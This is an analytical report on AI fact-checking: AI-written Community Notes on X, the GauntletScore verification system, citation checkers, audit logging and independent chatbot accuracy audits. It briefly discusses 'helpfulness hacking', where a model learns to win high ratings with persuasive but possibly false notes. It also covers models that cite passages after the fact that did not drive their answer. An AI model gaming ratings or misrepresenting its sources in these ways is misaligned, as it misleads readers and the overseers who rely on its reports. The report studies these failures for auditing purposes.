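The admission tests assess a writer's trial notes as a group, so they could miss one false note even if they measured accuracy. The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to checking whether the evidence supports the claim. Several of the other filters learn from past ratings or are meant to predict future ones, so if raters regularly miss a certain kind of mistake, these filters will miss it too.

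### The company's results

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those X displayed. Its displayed notes received 55 percent of the views, while contributors gave 22 percent of their ratings to the notes it proposed. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

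AI writers also covered many posts that no human had written about. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had only AI notes, 30 percent had only human notes, and the rest had both. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42 percent as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write their own. But contributors may instead have missed the post or stopped writing notes, and the figures are consistent with all three explanations.

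Evidence is mixed on whether AI discourages people from taking part in Community Notes. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that found declines in note requests, contributors, notes and ratings after X introduced Grok's replies in March 2025. Zhou and Hou measured the declines against an estimated trend, so other changes on X could have contributed to them. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street, found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while the number of AI notes grew rapidly.

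*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported in November 2025 that an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since September 1. By May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all displayed notes, according to Indicator. A systematic mistake by one of these accounts can affect many posts before raters recognize the pattern.

Miller and colleagues evaluated the Community Writer's notes on ratings, views, speed and display, but did not check whether the notes were accurate. Their comparison with other writers also doesn't control for costs or for which feeds the writers used. The company has released the writer's code and publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can test many of its claims.

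### AI and human notes on the same posts

R Street found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI-written notes and 8.9 percent of human-written ones. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8 percent of the AI notes helpful and 68.5 percent of the human ones. The two groups are not directly comparable, because AI writers work from a list of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

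Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI-written and human-written Community Notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer that used Grok-4-fast for research and GPT-5-mini for writing, and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on those posts, and the AI and human notes received a total of 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

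The AI notes received better ratings from all three political groups:

| Raters | AI notes: average share of helpful ratings | Human notes: average share of helpful ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

X nevertheless displayed only 13.1 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. Timing explains much of this difference. The AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of notes, 66 percent of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes a median of 51, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6 percent of the AI notes and 22.8 percent of the human notes, a difference that could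 easily be due to chance.

The human notes in this study did about twice as well as the 8.9 percent average in R Street's data. This suggests much of the AI writers' lead in the simple comparison comes from working on posts where any decent note has a better chance.

The two researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0 percent of the comparisons were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8 percent and the human note in 13.2 percent. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems real, but it is modest when the same people judge both notes.

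Raters, who can give reasons for their ratings, praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes and complained less often about bias and speculation. Among critical ratings, the share that called the note incorrect was about the same for AI notes (24.0 percent) and human notes (22.6 percent). AI notes received fewer critical ratings overall, so raters may still have found errors in them less often. But the similar shares suggest that better sourcing and a more neutral tone explain more of the AI notes' advantage than fewer perceived errors do.

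The AI writer's main weakness was that it corrected posts that needed no correction. Raters chose "not needed" in 36.6 percent of their critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes. They often chose it because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, partly because it had no tools for reverse image search or watermark detection.

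### Approval is not accuracy

The best evidence that displayed notes are accurate comes from medicine. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen, Desai and colleagues, which found that 97 percent of the volunteer-written notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Because the study predates X's AI writers and covers a subject with many authoritative sources, it doesn't show how accurate AI notes are on breaking news or altered photos.

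AI writers could also weaken the link between ratings and accuracy. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, warned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model that learns to win high ratings gets better at writing persuasive notes that may be false. No study described here shows that this has happened, but CN Grok learns from what raters previously found helpful.

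Raters do catch some errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes an AI note, written during Donald Trump's second term, claiming that his presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters kept it from being published. They also never approved a note by the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle that wrongly dated a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it and later deleted the post. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

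These cases do not show how often raters catch false notes, because nobody has counted the false notes that raters approved. Most notes never reach a final verdict. R Street's percentages imply that about 80 percent of AI notes and 87 percent of human notes remained undecided. Some had too few ratings, while others had plenty of support but only from one political side. The absence of a note is therefore no evidence that a post is true, and an undecided note may be accurate.

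A shortage of raters also limits a newer system, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that their feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. X still displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part.

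Grok's replies and Community Notes sometimes contradict each other. Wack and Warren found 152 posts that Grok had rated true but that carried a displayed note. These posts had 171 notes, and in 98 of them the writer called the post's central claim false. Claude Sonnet 5 classified the notes. If its classifications are correct, either Grok or the note is wrong in each of those 98 cases, but the researchers did not establish which. In many of the other notes, the writer added context or objected to a misleading impression, which could be compatible with Grok's verdict.

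A Grok reply and a Community Note can agree and both be wrong, because they can share an error, such as one from a planted page that turned up in both searches. The Community Writer runs on Grok models, and the AI writer in Li and Bakker's study used one for its research. In the same study, 2.6 percent of the human-written notes linked to Grok as a source.

Human raters are more independent than another Grok model because they can open a budget document or recognize a joke or the town in a photo. But the algorithm receives only their ratings, so it cannot distinguish someone who checked the sources from someone who liked the wording. Professional fact-checkers could measure accuracy by checking a random sample of displayed and rejected AI notes without seeing who wrote them or how people rated them. Because the data is public, researchers could do this without X's permission and separately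 from any audits that the law requires of large platforms.

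## Verdicts that can be traced: GauntletScore and rule-based citation checks

A rating on a Community Note does not record what the rater read, so nobody can later work out why a note passed. Some developers build fact-checkers that store each step towards a verdict. GauntletScore, a commercial system, stores several models' answers about a claim and combines them with a fixed formula. Rule-based citation checks use ordinary software instead of a model to settle questions such as whether a cited page exists.

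### From questions to a verdict

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe the system, which their company Genstrata sells. It works in five stages:

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it has received and what needs checking.
2. The system breaks the claim into parts and puts a question about each part, with a fixed set of possible answers, to models from different providers. The paper calls these models readers.
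3. A ledger stores every answer with its reader, source and strength.
4. A fixed formula combines the answers into a probability.
5. A disagreement rule decides whether contradictions count, and the system returns a level such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true".

The formula is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Each answer multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that answer is if the claim is true than if it is false:

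new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A cap limits the ratio, so one very confident answer cannot decide the verdict. Evidence from the same origin counts once, and a partial answer counts for less than a full one. Genstrata does not publish the cap or the ratios, so the numbers in the example below are invented. The cap is 5, and the claim is that Eastmere cut its library budget by 8 percent and closed two branches.

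| Evidence on the budget | Ratio before the rules | Ratio used | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| Adopted budget gives 8 percent | 20 | 5 (capped) | 5 to 1 |
| Auditor's report gives 8 percent | 3 | 3 | 15 to 1 |
| Newspaper article quotes the adopted budget | 4 | 1 (same origin) | 15 to 1 |

Odds of 15 to 1 are a probability of 94 percent. Without the cap and the origin rule, the odds would have been 240 to 1, or 99.6 percent. Suppose the library register confirms only one of the two closures, a partial answer with a ratio of 2, which gives the second part a probability of 67 percent. The whole claim holds only if both parts do, so if the parts are independent, its probability is 0.94 × 0.67, or 63 percent. The ledger shows that the doubt comes from the branch closures.

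If one reader then misread the budget and said it contradicts the 8 percent figure, a ratio of 1/5 would cut the odds on that part from 15 to 3. GauntletScore ignores a contradiction unless a second reader agrees with it. This prevents one careless reader from lowering the odds on a true claim, but it also leaves the odds on a false claim too high when only one reader notices the mistake.

### A tie at the top of the leaderboard

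Hobbs and Hinson tested the system on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims, mostly written by language models, each paired with a document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the small model of that name, also introduced this collection. It combined ten older datasets at first and now has eleven. The score for each dataset is its balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, and the overall score is the plain average of the eleven.

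Because the benchmark supplies the document, Hobbs and Hinson switched off GauntletScore's web search and its weighing of different sources. The result therefore doesn't measure how the system performs when a search returns nothing or turns up a planted page. With only one document per claim, the formula also had much less to combine than in the Eastmere example.

The two founders tested GauntletScore carefully. Before the test, they froze the system and committed to a plan for stopping early, and they ran each of the 29,320 test claims only once. GauntletScore scored 79.51, and the best published system in mid-November 2026, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45. The two are tied, since GauntletScore's 95 percent interval (78.47 to 80.53) includes nimble-v4-max's score.

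A single claim can change the overall score by more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims, so each one counts for 100 / (57 × 2 × 11), or 0.08 points, of the overall score. GauntletScore also did unusually well on this dataset, scoring 76.45 against 67.6 for nimble-v4-max. Without this dataset, GauntletScore would average 79.8 and nimble-v4-max 80.6.

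AggreFact-CNN also has doubtful labels. When Seo and colleagues rechecked a sample from it, the number of items labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. If the test claims have similar problems, some of the errors GauntletScore caught there may be supported claims that were mislabeled. Hobbs and Hinson present this dataset as evidence that the system suits long documents in regulated industries such as medicine, but 57 claims with doubtful "unsupported" labels are weak evidence.

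### Where the verdicts went wrong

Two of the three readers, A and B, are decision models, which pick an answer from a fixed list, attach a probability and write no text. Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model. It costs more, so the system skips it when A and B both label a claim "supported" with high confidence. The table compares GauntletScore with each reader working alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

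| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.00 |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.67 |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.81 |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.63 |

Reader C alone did about as well as the whole system, since the 0.37-point gap is well within the noise. GauntletScore's clear addition to Reader C is the ledger. GauntletScore also makes a different mix of mistakes, accepting more supported claims and catching fewer unsupported ones, as expected given that it ignores lone contradictions.

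*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports an even larger difference between two models with nearly equal scores. On 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8 and the decision model Jev 73.3, but Jev passed 23 percent of the unsupported claims and Astra 14 percent. Jev costs about 1/187 as much, so a developer who looked only at balanced accuracy would probably choose it and let through many more unsupported claims.

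GauntletScore's published rates imply about 5,200 wrong verdicts on the full test. In roughly 4,100 of them it rejected a supported claim, and in 1,100 it accepted an unsupported one. Because the system stores every answer, Hobbs and Hinson could trace verdicts to the stage that decided them:

| What decided the verdict | Verdicts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readers A and B confidently agreed on "supported" | 5,911 | 74 |
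| Readers A and B outvoted Reader C | 175 | 31 |
| A rule that compares numbers in the claim and the source | 136 | 107 |
| A rule that withholds confirmation when A and B both doubt the whole claim | 53 | 36 |
| Everything else | about 23,000 | about 4,900 |

The rule about numbers was wrong nearly four times out of five. It may still have raised the score, because unsupported claims are rarer in most of the datasets, so each one counts for more. Almost all the errors fall in the last row, which the paper does not break down.

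Balanced accuracy was lowest on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, at 59.98, where the leading published systems all score between 59 and 61. On WiCE, which tests claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71 percent of the supported claims, compared with 88 percent for Reader A. In a sample of 30 errors from WiCE, the system's own mistakes mostly came from being too strict, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or not confirming a claim because a trivial detail was missing. AI agents reviewed that sample, and no person checked their work.

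### Questions that software can settle

*Stop asking large language models to verify large language models* (2026), a July post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers give models too many checking tasks. A second model can accept an invented citation or repeat the first model's assumptions. Many of the questions it answers have exact answers that a program can look up:

- whether the cited source exists and the address leads to it
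- whether the author, title and date match
- whether the source is recent enough for the claim
- whether it appears on a list of retracted or unreliable sources
- whether the quoted words appear in it
- whether the document has changed since someone registered it

The program also records which rule produced each objection. The Tribunal's quotation check and X's link test both work this way. A model then judges only whether a passage supports the claim. Experts interpret conflicting evidence, and a person makes the final decision when the stakes are high.

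The post's author tested part of this idea in a simulation called Ancestor. One program picked a citation, a second scored it by fixed rules, and a third accepted or rejected it by comparing the score with a set threshold. Each citation started with 100 points and could lose some for its age, web domain or suspicious wording. In the first run, which had 100 rounds, the simulation used only genuine citations that the author had checked by hand, and it accepted all of them.

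The second run mixed 50 genuine citations with 50 fabricated or conspiratorial ones. Random draws produced about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated entries:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entries | 19 | 33 | 52 |
| Genuine entries | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Every entry the rules rejected was fabricated (precision 1.00), but they caught only 19 of the 52 fabricated entries (recall 0.37). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.54.

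Such a checker gives users strong evidence when it rejects a citation but only weak evidence when it accepts one. Fabricated citations made up 52 percent of the total before the check and still made up 41 percent of the 81 that passed. If only 5 percent of citations were fabricated to begin with, the share among those that passed would be 3.2 percent. A green tick beside each accepted citation would therefore make the check seem far more reliable than it is.

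The perfect precision may not hold in ordinary use either. The fabricated entries were artificial and differed in age from the genuine ones. The rules checked for obvious signs such as conspiracy keywords, and fabricated health claims without those signs often passed. The genuine citations came from governments, journals and other established sources, which the rules were unlikely to penalize. If the rules rejected even 2 percent of genuine citations, and 5 percent of all citations were fabricated, about half of all rejections would be mistakes.

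Ancestor also did not look up whether a source existed or contained the quoted text, the checks the post recommends most strongly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools that look up references in scholarly databases, using 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 were nonexistent or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Genuine references flagged, of 71 |
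|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Most of these tools have the opposite weakness to Ancestor. RefChecker, which also uses a language model for suspicious cases, missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. Even an exact lookup can fail to match a genuine reference, because the program first has to extract the title and authors from a PDF, and the databases do not contain every real publication. A failed match is therefore a reason for a person to check the source, not proof that it is invented. Most of the faulty references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools is uncertain.

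### Refusing approval when evidence is missing

*Stop asking large language models to verify large language models* also recommends that a checker "fail closed", which means refusing approval when it cannot complete a check. The checker should return one of three results: verified, rejected or unresolved. Under this rule, a citation would be unresolved if the site blocks automated visitors from the page or if a database entry is missing.

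Hölter, Geis and colleagues built a system of this kind, described in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026). Ordinary code checks a medical bill against the fee rules, such as the maximum number of blood samples. A language model then decides whether the patient's notes support each item. To answer that the notes support or contradict an item, the model must quote them word for word. If it doesn't, the program discards the verdict and records the evidence as incomplete.

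The team tried four open models on 36 invented cases. The published counts add up to 144 outcomes for each method:

| | Correct outcomes | Bills wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything in one step | 118 | 16 |
| Rules, required quotations and refusal | 111 | 6 |

Wrong approvals fell, but nine of the ten avoided came from one model, MedGemma 27B. The quotation rule also discarded 21 verdicts on single items, 19 of which were correct. Some of the 21 came from a second version of the system. In one case, the notes recorded that the doctor had not carried out an examination. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered that the notes contradicted the bill, but it gave no quotation, so the program returned no decision.

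For a bill or a published fact-check, losing a few verdicts may be acceptable if it means fewer wrong approvals, as long as someone works through the unresolved cases. However, a bad quotation can easily satisfy the rule, because the program checks only that the quoted words appear in the notes, and even a single matching letter would pass.

### What a trace proves

A complete trace shows what the system read, what each model answered and which rule was used to reach the verdict from those answers. GauntletScore calculates its result from the stored answers with a fixed formula, so Genstrata can recalculate it. Outsiders cannot, because Genstrata keeps the rules and thresholds secret.

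A trace does not prove that the source is true, so a verdict based only on the campaign group's report of a 40 percent cut could have a complete trace and still be wrong. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) therefore defines verification relative to a stated set of rules, not to truth in the world. Two auditors who disagree can then see whether they applied different standards of evidence.

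A trace also does not prove that a model's stated reason caused its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually used the passage. A model can answer from memory and then attach whichever passage looks suitable.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by tampering with the evidence. Given five passages, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

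Between 9 and 15 percent of the model's citations moved in this way on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 3 percent did on a fourth set from other web pages. The model was again the small, old Qwen2.5-7B, so current systems may have quite different rates. Three search agents trained from it with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful. The test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show which passage, if any, produced the original answer. To find out whether a passage mattered to a verdict, an auditor has to remove or change it and run the model again, which requires a good log.

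### What an auditor needs from the log

To repeat a verdict, an auditor needs at least these records:

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim as received and as rewritten | To see whether the system checked the right statement |
| Every query, with the search service, settings and time | To see what the system looked for, and when |
| The full ranked results, including empty lists and errors | To tell a failed search from evidence against the claim |
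| A copy of each page the system opened, with the time | To read what the model read, even if the page has changed |
| The evidence packet in its original order | To see what the system left out |
| The exact model version, settings and full prompts | To run the same step again |
| The model's raw answer and every rule applied to it | To see whether the model or a rule decided the verdict |

Ordinary code should write this log, because a model can report a search that never took place. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark, shows how to store the searches. Its code saves each full search response under a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the query, the settings and a cut-off date. When someone repeats the test, the code reads the saved response instead of searching again.

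Saved responses are necessary because search services change. Fang and Mackenzie note that commercial search results can vary with time, location and service version. They run their own search program for more control, but it still draws on a changing web. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which uses a hosted search service, acknowledges that nobody can repeat its runs exactly and recommends that researchers publish the raw results.

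*LongSearchEval* (2026) distinguishes three ways to repeat an evaluation. Recalculating the result from saved records should give the same answer. Rerunning the judge model may give a different one, because the provider may have revised the model and its output can vary between runs. Reopening the live pages may produce different evidence. An auditor who gets a different verdict needs to know whether the calculation, the judge model's output or the evidence has changed.

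Repeating a search can give slightly different results even when the collection of documents is fixed. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reran 147 logged database requests against the same data, and 144 returned the same rows. The other three limited the number of results, and several rows were tied for the last place, so the database could return any of them. A fixed rule for breaking ties removes this problem.

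Even a complete log can be of little use. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes testing logs with the questions an auditor would ask. For the Eastmere verdict, a program should be able to start from "8 percent" and find the line in the adopted budget, the figure the model extracted and the result of the comparison.

GauntletScore's customers can download a report with the sources, the passages and a short reason for each verdict. Hobbs and Hinson also released the 29,320 benchmark verdicts and the scoring program, so anyone can confirm the score of 79.51. But they keep the code, prompts, rules, thresholds and names of the readers secret, so nobody outside Genstrata can reproduce any verdict. Genstrata itself may lose that ability when a provider changes or retires one of the models, which is one reason it plans to train and host its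 own.

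## Independent audits: Full Fact's public test and existing audit rules

People who cannot see a company's logs can still question its system and score the answers. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, began doing this regularly in 2026. Its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and published the first results in October in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

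### Twenty-two questions, asked every day

The charity scores each answer on five criteria:

- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence
- transparency: whether the chatbot admits uncertainty and cites good sources
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the answer stays the same over time and when the question is worded differently
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

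For the first report, the team tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026). The team annotated the models' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact published them with its own benchmark answers, which serve as the answer key.

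The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but most working-age adults in England pay for them. In a handful of cases a model's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

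The method's main strength is that it repeats the questions every day. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer on 60 of 70 days and a wrong one on the other ten. A one-day test would have an 86 percent chance of recording the chatbot as correct. Daily testing reveals the ten wrong answers and shows how long a model takes to update its answer after a rule changes.

Repeating the questions daily doesn't make up for how few there are. Five models answering 22 questions for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers but cover only 22 subjects, nearly all of them British. One more failed question would change a model's score by 4.5 percentage points. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has 22,066 questions and answers built from the British government's website. Nobody could annotate answers to that many questions by hand every day, so a daily test of that size would need automatic scoring, which has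 the weaknesses of judge models described earlier.

Full Fact also can't see what happened between the question and the answer. If a chatbot gives last year's benefit rate, it may have found an old page, misread a current one, or answered without searching. Each cause needs a different fix, and only the company has the logs needed to identify it.

Publishing the answer key lets anyone dispute it, but it also lets developers correct their systems on exactly these 22 questions, and a chatbot that searches the web may find the key. Later rounds will therefore need some questions that Full Fact keeps secret until it has collected the chatbots' responses.

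The charity has interests of its own. It employs fact-checkers, offers AI tools, and concluded from an earlier trial that chatbots "cannot replace the role of fact checkers". It publishes its questions and answers, so others can check them for bias. Chatbots also cite Full Fact's articles. If an article contains a mistake, a chatbot may repeat it, and fact-checkers who rely on the same article will mark the answer as correct.

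### The trial before the benchmark

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims it was about to debunk, and it published the results in August. Reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to the models just before Full Fact's article on the claim came out. They asked again afterwards to see whether the article had changed the answers.

The team identified 39 major errors in five months. That number matches the entries in its published list, and several entries cover more than one model. Counted by model, the list contains 67 wrong answers:

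| Model | Wrong answers before Full Fact's article | Wrong answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

These are counts, not error rates, because Full Fact does not give the number of questions each model answered correctly. The claims were also harder than average. Professional fact-checkers had picked the claims because they were misleading people, and most involved pictures or videos that had just begun to circulate.

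The models also shared errors. At least two were wrong on 17 of the list's 33 entries from before publication, and on 12 of these, models from different companies gave the same wrong answer. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook footage of a September 2025 march for footage of a May 2026 march. Someone who doubted one chatbot and asked another would sometimes have got the same wrong answer.

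Full Fact asked Grok whether Prime Minister Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly said he had not, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Scoring only the verdict would have counted both answers as correct.

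In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. It linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks. Models also rejected genuine material. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and said so again after Full Fact had published its check.

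### What the companies objected to

OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used the API, which software developers use to access a model, and so had not tested ChatGPT as most people use it. It added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google objected that the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. X did not respond.

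Evidence supports the objection about the API. Before three state elections in eastern Germany in 2024, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch found that 45 to 60 percent of Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate. In a browser, the Gemini chatbot blocked nearly all questions about the elections, so ordinary users would seldom have seen those errors. Because a model can behave very differently through an API than in a browser, an auditor who wants to know what the public sees has to test the public product.

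OpenAI's point about links may explain some of the stranger answers. When given a link to an AI-made picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. A model that couldn't open the post could only have guessed. But people paste links into chatbots, and a system that can't see a picture should decline to describe it.

Google's reply is weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro was from Google's newest generation of models at the time of the trial, and it still gave seven wrong answers before the articles appeared. Google ran its own check only after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were probably already online. Its chatbot could have found answers in them that the models in the trial had to work out without them.

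### Broadcasters as auditors

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test in 2025. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The researchers worked with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, so the test did not depend on one country's news or one organization's judgment.

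The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. According to the EBU release reprinted by Library Learning Space, Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent, so the overall figure of 45 percent doesn't describe any of the four very well.

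A missing attribution can matter much more to the broadcaster whose reporting the assistant used than to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. The broadcasters have a commercial and political stake in this, and the EBU (2025) used the study to press regulators to enforce laws on digital services and media pluralism. That stake doesn't make the journalists' ratings wrong, but it is a reason to report accuracy and sourcing separately, as the study did.

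The EBU also wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it still cited the October 2025 figures when it called for enforceable accountability at a United Nations event in Geneva (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures describe 2025 assistants and are a poor guide to the ones people use now.

### Voting information in ten US states

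A June 2026 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, covers newer models. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested the default free models of six companies before the US midterm elections, using 20 questions for each of ten states. Fifteen were ordinary questions about matters such as registration and postal voting, and five contained a false or misleading claim. The researchers asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

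They had consulted current and former election officials about the questions, and they wrote full answers from official sources before scoring. A language model checked each answer to an ordinary question for omissions and mistakes, and seven analysts then scored it. The table gives the share of those answers that were accurate and complete.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
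| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

About 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16 percent left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. DeepSeek relied on information from past elections in 20 percent of its English answers. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3. The ISD researchers had chosen states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the models would probably do better nationwide.

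The models handled false claims much better. None endorsed the claim in a question more than 4 percent of the time, although Muse Spark took no clear position in 22 percent of its English answers and Gemini in 18 percent. Full Fact's October results were similar, with few repeated falsehoods and more trouble with current, local rules. But the false claims were mostly about old controversies with plenty of published corrections. In Full Fact's trial, where the claims were new, the models accepted many false ones.

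The figures for false claims also depend on a judge model, a language model that scored all 600 of those answers. Analysts checked 5 percent of them, or about 30, and put the judge's accuracy at between 92 and 100 percent. That is accurate enough to support the finding that endorsements were rare, but not to rank models that differ by a few points.

de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. They asked each question only once per model and language, so they cannot distinguish a stable gap from a bad day. And they tested five of the models through an API, while they had to type the questions for Muse Spark into Meta's chatbot, so its results are not directly comparable with the rest.

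OpenAI has since announced, in an October update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now draws on voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. The June scores may therefore understate the quality of the answers voters saw in late October, and a test through the API might not detect the change. States United's *AI and Elections*, another study from before the midterms, found that accuracy was improving but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers.

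### One subject, two very different failure rates

In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported that 90 percent of chatbot answers about elections failed its test. ISD's comparable figure for English was 29 percent. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that the company put 3,136 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and had experts judge 12,542 answers.

Much of the gap could come from how each group defined failure. Forum AI failed an answer for a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor choice of source, while ISD's analysts looked for answers that were wrong, outdated or incomplete. The two groups also asked different questions. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Without the individual answers, nobody can tell how many contained a false statement and how many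 only cited a source the experts disliked. ISD makes its answers and scores available to researchers on request.

An audit may give different results when repeated, even if the auditor publishes everything. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that anyone who repeats its recurring test of chatbots on false news claims weeks later will probably get different answers. In that case, the saved answers are the only evidence of how the chatbot responded on the day of the test.

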